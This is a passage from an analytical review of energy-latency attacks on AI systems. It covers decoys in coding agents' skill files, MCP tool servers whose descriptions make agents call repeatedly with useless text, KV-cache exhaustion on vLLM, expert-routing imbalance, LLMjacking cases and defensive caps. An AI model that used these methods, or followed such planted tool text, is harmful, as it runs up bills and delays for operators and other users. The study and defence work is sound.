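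Kumar and colleagues made 90 small synthetic tasks for coding agents and put their decoys in a README file, the code or a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Decoys in skill files caused the largest increases.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Factor | Output tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 to 795 | 4.3 | 2,657 to 9,929 | 3.7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 to 622 | 2.8 | 2,495 to 10,545 | 4.2 |
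| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 to 9,175 | 12.7 | 182 to 389 | 2.1 |

The finished programs passed all their tests, so a developer who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong. The abstract gives a maximum increase of 17 times, but the largest average in the results is 12.7 times.

Counting only reasoning tokens can miss most of the extra computation that an attack on an agent causes. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three agents because its reasoning increased least. It seems less robust when measured by output tokens, which rose by a factor of 4.2, more than for either of the other agents, because agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoys. Even with decoys in README files and code, where Claude Code's reasoning hardly changed, it wrote more than twice as many output tokens as usual.

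Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, attack through the tool itself. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for exchanging requests and results. The attacker runs a tool server that offers a useful function, and changes only the text that the agent reads: the descriptions of the tool's inputs and the messages that it returns. These tell the agent that the job is still in progress and that it must call again, each time with a long piece of text that serves no purpose. After a set number of calls, the server returns the correct result. A search program tries small changes to the wording and keeps those that lead to more calls or longer ones. Formally, it looks for the wording θ that maximises

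E[C(τ)], subject to Pr[success] ≥ p_min

where τ is the sequence of calls and replies that θ produces, C is the number of tokens that the model writes during it, and p_min is the lowest acceptable rate of completed tasks.

The group tested six models on 464 requests from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Output grew most for Mistral Large on BFCL, from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. On ToolBench, Llama-3.3-70B's output grew from 260 tokens to 81,830, a factor of 315, and the model still completed 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. The smallest increase in output was by a factor of 65.5. Energy use rose by factors of about 100 to 561.

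Zhou and colleagues describe the factor of 658 as an increase in the cost per query, but it measures only the increase in output tokens. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model also processes its earlier output again. If it writes 57,000 tokens in ten steps of 5,700, it processes 45 earlier blocks again, counting repeats, for a total of 256,500 tokens. Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens, and many services discount text they have already processed, but the bill could still rise by a different factor from the output.

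The researchers measured these figures in a simulator they built from an open-source agent program, and deliberately did not test production agents. Every request needed only one tool, and they left out the few that never led to a tool call. An ordinary task therefore took very few tokens, which makes the factors large. If the same attack added 57,000 tokens to a task that normally uses 20,000, the factor would be about 4. The attack also depends on someone connecting the malicious server to their agent, and on the agent continuing to call a tool that has not yet delivered anything.

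## From 2026: whether one user's request slows the others

The attacks on language models described so far make a single request use much more computation. This affects other users only if the request takes up something they need at the same time, such as a place in a batch or memory. Gu and colleagues therefore argue that one can't tell from an amplification factor alone whether a service will fail. The outcome also depends on the service's spare capacity, whether delayed work queues up, and which resources the users share.

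In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how a server divides its resources. They found that long outputs hardly delay other users while the GPU has free memory. Once that memory runs out, some users can wait for minutes.

### Static and continuous batching

A GPU reads the model's weights once per decode step, no matter how many requests it is serving, so servers save time by processing requests in batches. With static batching, the server starts a group of requests together and admits no others until the longest has finished. With continuous batching, it can admit new requests and release finished ones at every step.

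Suppose a server has room for two requests at a time. Request B needs eight tokens, while A, C and D need two each.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, place 1 | A | A | – | – | – | – | – | – | C | C |
| Static, place 2 | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | D | D |
| Continuous, place 1 | A | A | C | C | D | D | – | – | – | – |
| Continuous, place 2 | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | – | – |

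If an attacker stretches B to 800 tokens, C and D wait until step 801 with static batching, but still start at steps 3 and 5 with continuous batching. B takes up one of the two places for longer, but on a server with 50 places it would use only a fiftieth of the capacity.

Wang and colleagues measured time to first token (TTFT), which is how long a user waits for the answer to begin, and time per output token (TPOT), which is the average gap between tokens after that. With 50 to 75% of requests hostile, TTFT rose by only 3 to 5.7% and TPOT by about 7%. TPOT should rise slightly, because each step also reads the KV cache of every running request, and long answers make that cache larger.

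Miao and colleagues' Chatter Attack doubled or tripled the time to first token (TTFT) when only 10% of requests were malicious, perhaps because the very long answers it caused left the server short of memory.

Long prompts can also delay other users' next tokens by keeping the GPU's arithmetic units busy. *Optimization and Tuning*, the operator guide for the serving program vLLM, describes a remedy called chunked prefill. The server splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them alongside other users' decode steps, which get priority. vLLM does this by default wherever it can.

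### Blocks, queues and preemption

Continuous batching frees a request's place in the batch when the request ends. Until then, the request keeps all its memory and takes more with every token.

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, introduced vLLM to use this memory better. Earlier systems reserved enough room for the longest answer each request could produce. In tests of those systems, only 20 to 38% of the KV cache memory held actual tokens. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, and gives a request another block only when the request has filled its last one. This lets many more requests run at the same time.

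The disadvantage is that vLLM admits requests before the lengths of their answers are known. If too many answers grow at once, the server runs out of blocks before any of them is finished. It then preempts a request, removing it from the batch and freeing all its blocks. Kwon and colleagues chose to preempt the latest arrivals first so that the oldest requests can finish.

The server must later restore the blocks it removed. It can copy them to the computer's main memory and back, or discard them and compute them again; vLLM now recomputes them by default. Recomputing is faster than generating the text the first time, because the server already has the tokens and can process them together, like a prompt. But it still repeats work, and the user sees the answer pause partway through.

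### How many requests fill a 48 GB card

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, among other models, on Nvidia L40S cards with 48 GB of memory each. The model's configuration file, published by its developer Qwen, lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same numbers of layers and heads. At two bytes per number, and with both a key and a value to store, each token takes

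2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

The researchers let vLLM use 90% of the card's memory, or 43.2 GB. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) gives the model's size as 8.2 billion parameters, which take up 16.4 GB at two bytes each. That leaves 26.8 GB for the cache, enough for about 182,000 tokens, or slightly fewer after the server reserves working memory.

| Prompt and answer together | Cache per request | Requests that fill the card |
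|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 44 MB | about 600 |
| 2,000 tokens | 295 MB | 91 |
| 8,000 tokens | 1.2 GB | 23 |
| 32,768 tokens | 4.8 GB | 6 |

Long requests also hold their memory for longer. At the 35 milliseconds per token that Wang and colleagues measured without an attack, an answer of 300 tokens takes about 10 seconds and one of 8,000 takes more than four and a half minutes. If the prompt is short, a request's memory use, summed over time, grows with the square of the answer's length, so the longer answer uses about 700 times as much memory for about 27 times as many tokens. A provider that charges by the token therefore charges far too little for long requests relative to the memory they use.

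These numbers vary a lot between models. For OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues calculated that each token needs 800 KB of memory. A 40 GB card had room for only about 15,700 tokens, or fewer than eight requests of 2,048 tokens each. Qwen3-8B needs less memory per token partly because groups of four attention heads share one set of keys and values.

### Fill and Squeeze

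Wang and colleagues designed an attack on this shared memory. In the "Fill" phase, requests with long outputs use up the KV cache until the next request in the queue no longer fits. vLLM admits requests strictly in order of arrival, so every request behind that one has to wait, even if it would fit (head-of-line blocking). In the "Squeeze" phase, shorter requests keep the cache at its limit, so the server repeatedly preempts running requests and redoes their work.

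The researchers compared two versions of Fill and Squeeze with three older attacks, sent at fixed intervals. Engorgio suppresses the end-of-sequence token and LoopLLM induces repetition. ExtendAttack disguises parts of a question so that the model writes at length while decoding them. The table gives average TTFT for ordinary users and the number of preemptions, with each model running on a single GPU.

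| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s, 0 | 0.13 s, 0 | 0.08 s, 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s, 0 | 0.13 s, 0 | 0.10 s, 0 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s, 1,104 | 3.46 s, 3,414 | 1.07 s, 89 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s, 538 | 10.55 s, 3,179 | 13.29 s, 773 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 s, 618 | 97.83 s, 1,367 | 5.31 s, 1,098 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack | 35.95 s, 524 | 104.50 s, 1,380 | 16.08 s, 506 |

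Plain requests for long answers raised TTFT about 75-fold on Qwen3-8B, 742-fold on Gemma3-12B and 68-fold on the DeepSeek model, compared with a server that wasn't under attack. These figures come from the October 2026 revision of the paper. In the first version, from February, Wang and colleagues instead reported a slowdown of up to 20 to 280 times "compared to existing attacks". Compared with the strongest older attack in the revised table, the plain requests made users wait about 6 times as long on Qwen3-8B and 9 times as long on Gemma3-12B, but only 0.4 times as long on the DeepSeek model.

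The averages also don't show how unevenly the delay was spread across users. On Qwen3-8B, the average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds. If every blocked request had waited 400 seconds, fewer than 3% of requests would have accounted for the whole average, and the rest would have started almost at once. On Gemma3-12B, the average wait was 98 seconds and the slowest 1% waited at least 168 seconds, so the delay affected a large share of users.

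Answers also came more slowly once they had started. TPOT on Qwen3-8B rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds, a factor of 5.6. A full cache explains part of this slowdown, because the GPU then has to read 43.2 GB at each step, 2.6 times the 16.4 GB of weights it reads when the cache is empty. Preemption probably accounts for most of the rest, because a preempted answer stops until the server restores it.

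### Older attacks also exhaust the memory

Wang and colleagues' main results support a narrower claim than their abstract, which says that attacks that only lengthen outputs are largely ineffective against modern servers. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused hundreds or thousands of preemptions in all but one case, and ExtendAttack made users of the DeepSeek model wait 13.29 seconds on average, longer than the plain version of Fill and Squeeze did. Neither attack monitors the server's memory, but both fill it because their outputs are long.

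Of the three attacks, only Engorgio left TTFT unchanged on every model, and it probably didn't produce long outputs in these tests. It sent 4,613 requests to Qwen3-8B, while LoopLLM sent 295, which suggests that Engorgio's requests finished quickly. Other groups had also found that Engorgio worked poorly outside its original set-up. Its failure to change TTFT is therefore weak evidence about the effect of long outputs on other users.

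In a separate test on reasoning tasks, ExtendAttack alone raised the time to first token on Qwen3-8B to 20.1 seconds, and the plain version of Fill and Squeeze raised it to 21.3. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack raised it to 11.0 seconds and the plain version to only 1.1. When a model already writes long outputs, adapting the attack to the server's state seems to add little.

The older attacks did even better on SGLang, another widely used serving program. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM raised TTFT to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze, and even Engorgio raised it to 201. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how SGLang admits requests. It reserves memory for each request's future output, up to 4,096 tokens, which reduces the risk of running out partway through an answer. But this means it can stop admitting new requests while much of its memory is still empty, so the queue blocks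 sooner.

On vLLM, Fill and Squeeze combined with ExtendAttack produced the longest waits on all three models. Its cost advantage is less consistent than the 30 to 40% saving stated in the abstract. The plain version cost 6% less than the cheapest older attack on Qwen3-8B, about 1% less on Gemma3-12B and 12% more on the DeepSeek model.

Wang and colleagues also ran parts of their attack separately on Qwen3-8B. With only the long requests, TTFT reached 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 for the full attack in the same experiment. With only the short ones, it stayed at 0.1 seconds and the server preempted no requests. Short requests evidently do no harm unless something else has already filled the cache. The long requests alone caused 854 preemptions and the full attack only 268, so the number of preemptions is a poor measure of how long users wait.

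### What the result depends on

The tests used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on how much of the cache one user could occupy. Wang and colleagues expect such a limit, or a fairer queue, to weaken the attack. The main tests used only models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the researchers launched their attacks only in isolated test environments.

Extra memory made waits much shorter when the researchers split a model across four GPUs instead of two, and with eight GPUs the attack no longer worked. Cache space grows faster than the number of GPUs, because the GPUs share one copy of the weights. By the calculation above, eight cards would have room for about 2.2 million tokens of Qwen3-8B, 12 times as many as one card. But the researchers kept the attack the same size as they added GPUs. A provider normally buys eight GPUs to serve more customers, whose requests would take up much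 of the extra memory, and an attacker could also send more requests.

The attack failed on a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, even on the default set-up. TTFT stayed at its normal level, though TPOT rose by 68%, from 32 to 54 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues explain that this model has a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and tends to end its answers early. The first reason looks wrong, because *CompKV* (2026) lists a native context of 131,072 tokens, though the researchers may have set a lower limit themselves. The tendency to stop early is a better explanation, because the attack worked on the DeepSeek model in the main table, which has the same architecture and needs the same memory per token but was trained to reason at length.

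### Uneven load in mixture-of-experts models

Users can also delay one another when a server spreads a batch over several GPUs, because each step lasts until the slowest GPU finishes. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of its 8 experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

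With expert parallelism, the operator places different experts on different GPUs, and all the GPUs must finish a layer before any can start the next. Ordinary text spreads the work fairly evenly, but *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that highly repetitive text does not, because repeated tokens have nearly identical activations and the router sends almost all of them to the same few experts. The GPUs that hold those experts become overloaded while the others sit idle.

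If a model uses k experts per token and the operator spreads them over M GPUs with e experts on each, the busiest GPU can have at most

min(k, e) ÷ (k ÷ M)

times its fair share of the work. For Mixtral on eight GPUs, with one expert on each, this is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, it is 8.

The measured delays were much smaller. Huang and colleagues filled batches of 16,384 tokens with requests, half or all of them hostile, and measured how long the server took to produce the first token.

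| Model | 8 GPUs, half hostile | 8 GPUs, all hostile | 32 GPUs, half hostile | 32 GPUs, all hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.61× | 2.48× | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.50× | 1.91× | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.12× | 1.22× | 1.53× | 2.15× |
| Kimi-Linear, instruction-tuned | 1.10× | 1.28× | 1.32× | 1.63× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.07× | 1.22× | – | – |

The attacker can make the router favour a few experts but can't choose which ones, and they are often on different GPUs. The experts also account for only part of the time a prompt takes. On 32 GPUs, Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert layers took 3.22 times as long, but its time to first token (TTFT) rose by a factor of only 2.15.

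The 20 to 148% increase in time to first token (TTFT) given in the abstract is the range across 13 models on eight GPUs when the whole batch is hostile. No ordinary user is in such a batch, although later users have to wait for it to finish. For users who share a batch with an equal amount of hostile text, TTFT rises by 7 to 65%, which is a modest delay for such a large share of hostile traffic. However, the attack doesn't need long outputs, so capping output length does not prevent it.

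Huang and colleagues also sent prompts of 20,000 tokens to commercial services, at a low rate to avoid disruption. Repetitive prompts took longer than normal ones on all eight models, and the difference was often larger than on the researchers' own machines. GPT-OSS-20B took 3.7 times as long with repetitive prompts as with normal ones through a commercial service, but at most 1.2 times as long on their eight GPUs. They couldn't see how the providers had set up these models, so uneven routing may not be the only cause. The test also measured only the attacker's wait, not that of other customers.

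Operators can reduce the problem by placing the experts that receive repetitive text on different GPUs. In a simulation, this lowered a measure of the imbalance by 36.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs. This placement can't help a model such as Llama-4-Scout, which uses one expert per token, because that expert is always on a single GPU. vLLM can also use tensor parallelism instead of expert parallelism. Every GPU then holds a slice of each expert, so uneven routing should not leave any GPU idle.

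### Queues between devices and the cloud

Some systems run a small model on a camera or phone and send only the difficult inputs to a larger model in the cloud, much like the split network that Hong and colleagues attacked in 2020. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) examined how an attack that sends more images to the cloud affects the larger model's other users.

The small model in the tests classifies an image itself if the probability of its first choice exceeds that of its second by at least 0.72. GateDrain alters the image slightly to shrink this margin. It raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, so the cloud did 2.16 times as much work for the same number of requests. A single alteration reusable on any image raised the share to 79%. An attacker who can choose the images doesn't need to alter them, since nearly half of ordinary images already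 go to the cloud.

A twofold increase in work can cause a much larger increase in waiting if the cloud is already busy. For a simple queue with random arrivals, the average wait is

W = ρ ÷ (μ(1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of images that the cloud model can process per second and ρ is the share of this capacity in use. The larger model took 27.4 milliseconds per image, so μ is about 36.5. With 50 requests per second and no attack, 63% of the capacity is in use, and the formula gives an average wait of 47 milliseconds. At 93% it gives 364 milliseconds, and as ρ approaches 100% the wait grows without limit.

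In the simulation, the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds when half the requests were hostile, a factor of about 10.5. That factor depends largely on the queue limit. The simulated cloud held at most 64 images and rejected the rest, and 64 images at 27.4 milliseconds each take about 1,750 milliseconds. A longer queue would have produced a larger factor and fewer rejections. The factor also varied with the pattern of arrivals, ranging from 2.3 to 12.8 when requests were evenly spaced or grouped, mainly because the normal delay varied so much.

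Gu and colleagues timed the models on real hardware but simulated the queue. They ignored network delays and assumed that the cloud processes one image at a time, whereas a server that batches images could handle more per second. If the cloud could process twice as many images per second, the same attack would use only 50% of its capacity, less than the 63% that the simulated cloud normally uses.

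## Attacks seen in practice, 2024 to 2026

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on their own machines and sent only limited numbers of requests to commercial services. Criminals have also made other people pay for a language model's work, but in the recorded cases they used stolen access rather than crafted inputs. They take over a key or cloud account that a company uses to pay for its models, then send ordinary requests in very large numbers. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The victim gets the bill, as in a denial-of-wallet attack, but LLMjacking isn't an energy-latency attack in the usual sense, because each request takes no more work than the same request from an honest customer.

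### LLMjacking since 2024

The security company Sysdig defines LLMjacking as unauthorised use of language models in the cloud, through stolen credentials or servers left open to the internet. Sysdig says it coined the term in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* The name is based on "cryptojacking", in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computers.

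In the first reported attacks, intruders got in through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and targeted Anthropic's Claude models. GBHackers (2024) put the possible cost at more than $46,000 a day. At first the thieves used models that the victim had already activated, but by September 2024 they were activating models themselves. CyberInsider reports that Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, on a single day in July. Sysdig now put the daily cost at over $100,000 if the thieves used an expensive model. These early cost figures seem to be mostly estimates of what an attacker could spend rather than bills that victims received.

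Thieves first used the stolen access themselves and later began to sell it. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, on its decoy servers (honeypots) between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Techzine, one group searched for exposed servers, a second tested them, and a marketplace called silver.inc resold access to more than 30 model providers at a discount of 40 to 60%. The session count overstates the theft, because many attackers were only looking around. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic was probing for MCP tool servers. Pillar Security attributes that probing to a separate campaign, probably aimed at companies' internal systems.

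Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls such resellers "transfer stations". Many of their customers are developers who want cheap access to the best models, or who live where the provider doesn't offer them. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers connected a leaked key to a transfer station within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Victims have little chance of getting the money back.

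### The largest bills

Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had responded to several incidents that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Charges exceeded $100,000 in one day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations, according to passages quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

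The most detailed case involves Jet Night, a service that resells stolen access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. If the whole bill came from those calls, they cost an average of a little under $2 each. That is a lot for one call, since $2 would buy 200,000 output tokens at the price the ThinkTrap researchers paid for Gemini in 2025. The calls probably went to more expensive models or carried very long inputs, as coding agents' calls often do. The bill may also cover more than the eight hours.

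Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. It would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so the thieves probably earn far less than their victims lose. Even a low price is profitable because they don't pay for the tokens. Google's researchers believe the service could not make money at that price without stolen keys.

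Resellers of stolen access have no use for sponge examples because their customers want answers to their own questions. Wasted tokens would bring the account closer to its quota and make the theft easier to notice. Someone with a stolen key can also send more requests instead of making each one use more computation.

The theft can also cause an outage for the victim. In another of Google's cases, a resale operation used up the quotas on a company's account to serve its own customers. Once a quota runs out, a provider with spare capacity may still refuse the company's own requests.

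Press reports have sometimes made the attacks sound faster than Google did. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but the passage of Google's report that Infosecurity Magazine quotes describes large spikes within hours.

LLMjacking seems to have grown quickly during 2026. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, said that the group had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now saw a whole ecosystem. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) reports his remarks and adds that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. The price rise is useful evidence because it reflects what criminals will pay and doesn't depend on how many victims call in a particular security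 company.

### Cost harvesting

An attacker might also use stolen access only to run up the victim's bill. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls this cost harvesting in its 2026 Threat Hunting Report, and treats it as a separate technique from LLMjacking, in which the intruder wants to use or sell the model's output.

Business Standard gives the report's main figures, which cover July 2025 to June 2026. CrowdStrike used ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to classify the techniques it observed. Techniques for gaining access to models made up 16% of the total. Techniques in the "Impact" category, which covers the harm done at the end of an attack, made up 8%, and cost harvesting was the most common of these. The percentages count techniques, so they don't measure how many companies lost money to cost harvesting, or how much they lost.

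CrowdStrike's case study is from May 2026. An intruder used a stolen long-term key to access a cloud service that offers AI models, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 per second, before the service throttled the account. Many of the requests resembled paying customers' traffic because they varied in length and went to several models and regions. CrowdStrike presents the case as LLMjacking, which fits the evidence. The company refers to "large-scale financial and operational impact" in its summary, but Business Standard notes that the report gives no final bill.

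Clear examples of cost harvesting are harder to find, because an observer sees a stolen account and a sudden rise in use in both cases and has to guess what the intruder wanted. According to TechRadar, one intruder in Google's report kept checking the victim's billing page. The intruder may have been trying to do financial damage, or may have been a reseller who wanted to know how long the account would last. Neither company's published findings suggest that intruders used crafted inputs to make individual requests more expensive.

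Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks. Unit 42's article on stolen keys, for example, lists half a dozen Palo Alto products that might help. Competing companies have found the same kind of theft independently, so there is little doubt that it happens. Their figures are a less reliable guide to the typical loss, because a company has good reason to publish its most striking cases. Okta, which sells login systems, lists three recent losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. Google, Unit 42 and Okta each mention a loss of nearly $1 million, possibly from the same incident.

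### Token torching and the agent that made 500 calls

Security companies have also warned of attacks much closer to the ones in the research papers. In July 2026 Bitsight described "token torching", a name that Sumo Logic's *Token Torching* (2026) had already used in January. Stevens's *Token Torching*, written for Bitsight, lists three methods. An attacker can hide contradictory statements in a document that a model will read, hide a difficult puzzle in one, or write a prompt that leads to a long or repetitive answer. Researchers had already tested all three, and the hidden puzzle is essentially the OverThink attack.

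Stevens calls the methods "very effective" but gives no measurements. In an interview for IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*, Stevens said that Bitsight had not seen a confirmed case. A search of criminal forums and similar sites had found 275 results in which people claimed, without proof, to have carried out such an attack or discussed how to do so. Criminals had evidently heard of the idea, but people on such forums also boast and repeat news reports.

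Bitsight ends its article by recommending its own products, which mostly look for exposed servers and leaked credentials. They would help more against LLMjacking than against an attack that hides a puzzle in a document, because that attack needs no stolen password.

The security company Forcepoint simulated a related attack, which it calls agent-tool fan-out, on an AI agent. According to SC Media, the agent is a research assistant that looks up a topic, and a poisoned source returns a long list of "related topics" with each result. Because its instructions are to investigate related topics, the agent looks those up too and receives more. If each lookup returns five new topics, the first lookup leads to 5 more, then 25, then 125, then 625 in the fourth round.

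In a simulation run by Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh, an unprotected agent made 500 tool calls at a cost of $10. A second agent, with limits on calls and depth and an automatic stop, made one call at a cost of $0.02. Singh told SC Media that 500 was a ceiling set for the demonstration and that $0.02 per call was an assumed price. The $10 is the product of those two numbers, so neither it nor the call count measures how bad the attack can get. The 500-fold difference between the agents isn't an amplification factor either, because the protected agent stopped after one call and a real research task would normally need more.

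The simulation used a mock lookup tool, and Forcepoint has not seen the attack in the real world. Unsurprisingly, the simulation shows that an agent without limits can keep following such a list. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with malicious tool servers are better evidence of how many tokens such an attack could use, since they measured the output of six real models.

### OWASP's "unbounded consumption"

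Forcepoint took its scenario from a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. The list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit whose lists many companies use to set priorities. "Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth in the 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 list, published in August.

The category is much broader than energy-latency attacks. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that it began as "denial of service" and that the 2025 edition widened it to include denial of wallet. It now covers any case where an application lets people use a model without adequate limits. The result can be an outage, an unaffordable bill, or a copy of the model that a competitor trains on the answers to a very large number of queries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection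 Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The cause can be a crafted prompt, but the 2026 text, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), also mentions stolen credentials and manipulated workflows. LLMjacking therefore falls in the same category as sponge examples.

One of OWASP's examples is a long conversation in which no single request looks excessive. Because the model processes all the earlier turns again each time, the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 at first to about $0.50 by turn 100. If it rises steadily, the conversation costs about $25 in total. Many such conversations at once could cost hundreds of dollars without breaking any limit on the size of a request. (A 500-fold rise over 100 turns means that each turn adds about five times as much text as the first one contained, which is plausible if the model keeps reading documents or tool results.)

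Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that a vote among practitioners drove the rise of unbounded consumption to sixth place. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and data on 6,639 real incidents for 25%, the first time OWASP had combined the two. The new rank therefore reflects opinion more than attacks, and it is not a sign that crafted inputs have become common. Practitioners may still be right to worry more, since reasoning models and agents have made a single request more expensive, and some practitioners have probably dealt with stolen keys. OWASP's project has sponsors that sell AI security products, though hundreds of contributors worked on the list.

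### No confirmed sponge attack

Sysdig, Pillar Security, Google, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 have published no findings of a criminal using a crafted sponge input against a live service or device. The closest known cases are still researchers' own tests, such as a 2020 test on Microsoft's translation service.

A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack may leave little trace beyond a slow response or a larger bill, and the person who pays may blame a badly designed agent or a busy month. Singh points out that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at prompts, so both can miss an odd charge. A provider that loses money to a flat-fee subscriber has no obvious reason to tell anyone. Public incident data can also understate a known risk. OWASP's incident record alone would have left prompt injection, its top-ranked risk,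 out of the top ten, which OWASP attributes to companies' efforts to block it.

The gap in reporting is even larger for devices. The companies above mostly investigate cloud accounts, and wouldn't normally examine a camera whose battery ran down early or a robot whose object detector missed a few deadlines.

The lack of reports is some evidence against very large attacks on customers who pay by the token. LLMjacking came to light partly because its bills were too big to ignore, and a sponge attack that cost a company $1 million would probably also have led to an investigation. An attack that doubled a $500 bill could easily have gone unnoticed. Crystal Morin of Sysdig says that, similarly, someone using a stolen account may never be noticed unless they use an extremely large number of tokens.

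Criminals also have less to gain from sponge inputs than from stolen keys, because wasted tokens have no resale value. The more likely attackers want to hurt a particular company, as a competitor or extortionist might, or to distract its security staff during another break-in, as Stevens suggests. People already launch ordinary denial-of-service attacks for these reasons, so the motive is realistic, but they can often get the same result by flooding the service with traffic, which requires no knowledge of the model.

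## Limits on the work a request may cause

A service can limit the work that any request may cause without deciding whether the request is hostile. An attacker can't evade such a limit by making a request look harmless, but the limit also affects honest users whose requests need a lot of work. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a limit of this kind in 2020. It sets a maximum energy use based on measurements of ordinary inputs, and any input that exceeds the maximum gets an error.

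The cut-off is hard to set because ordinary inputs need different amounts of work. To accept every legitimate input, it must allow as much work as the most demanding one needs, and an attacker can use all of that allowance. In the United Nations documents mentioned earlier, the median translation had a length of 42 and the longest 180, so a cut-off that allowed all of them would let an attacker use about 4.3 times the median on every request. That is far less than the 30-fold increases of 2020, but the defender has to provide capacity for the worst case instead of the average.

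Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and latency sometimes varied by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations, so an energy or latency cut-off based on measurements from one machine could reject ordinary inputs on another. A limit on tokens or operations avoids this problem.

A cut-off on the energy used per input should be enough in many cases of battery drain, although it doesn't limit the number of inputs. A self-driving car can't just return an error when it reaches the cut-off, so its designers have to plan for the worst case and provide a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane while alerting the driver.

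### Before or after the expensive stage

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit how many items enter a resource-intensive stage, from emission caps, which limit how many leave it. An emission cap reduces the work of the stage itself only if the stage stops as soon as it reaches the cap.

An object detector's maximum-detections setting, which EVADE lowered to 10 as a defence, is an emission cap because it applies after non-maximum suppression. In principle, suppression could stop once it had kept ten boxes, which for 8,000 candidates would take at most about 80,000 comparisons instead of up to 32 million. But the code that YOLO detectors commonly use completes suppression before discarding the extra boxes. The setting limits how many objects reach the tracker in each frame, but on a crowded street a limit of ten would also remove real cars and pedestrians.

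A cap on the number of boxes entering suppression would limit the number of comparisons. *Can't Slow Me Down* relates the number of boxes a device can handle to its processing speed and memory bandwidth, so an operator could work out a cap from the required frame rate. According to *Overload*, a strict cap may make the detector miss some objects. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured suppression time under attack with different caps.

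The evidence is better for trackers. *TrackShield* (2026) limits how many tracks and detections enter each round of matching, with caps at the 99th percentile of ordinary counts. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called SlowTrack raised tracking time to 139.9 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin, and that these caps alone reduced it to 12.6 milliseconds. Adding measures that respond to signs of an attack reduced it to 6.3. The tracker's output is then on time but still less accurate than without an attack.

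A cap can also do more damage than the attack. *TrackFlood* places a cap between the detector and the tracker. According to Gu and colleagues, it reduced the attack's slowdown from 8–17% to 1–3%, but let through only 42–67% of ordinary detections.

### Output caps and requests for brevity

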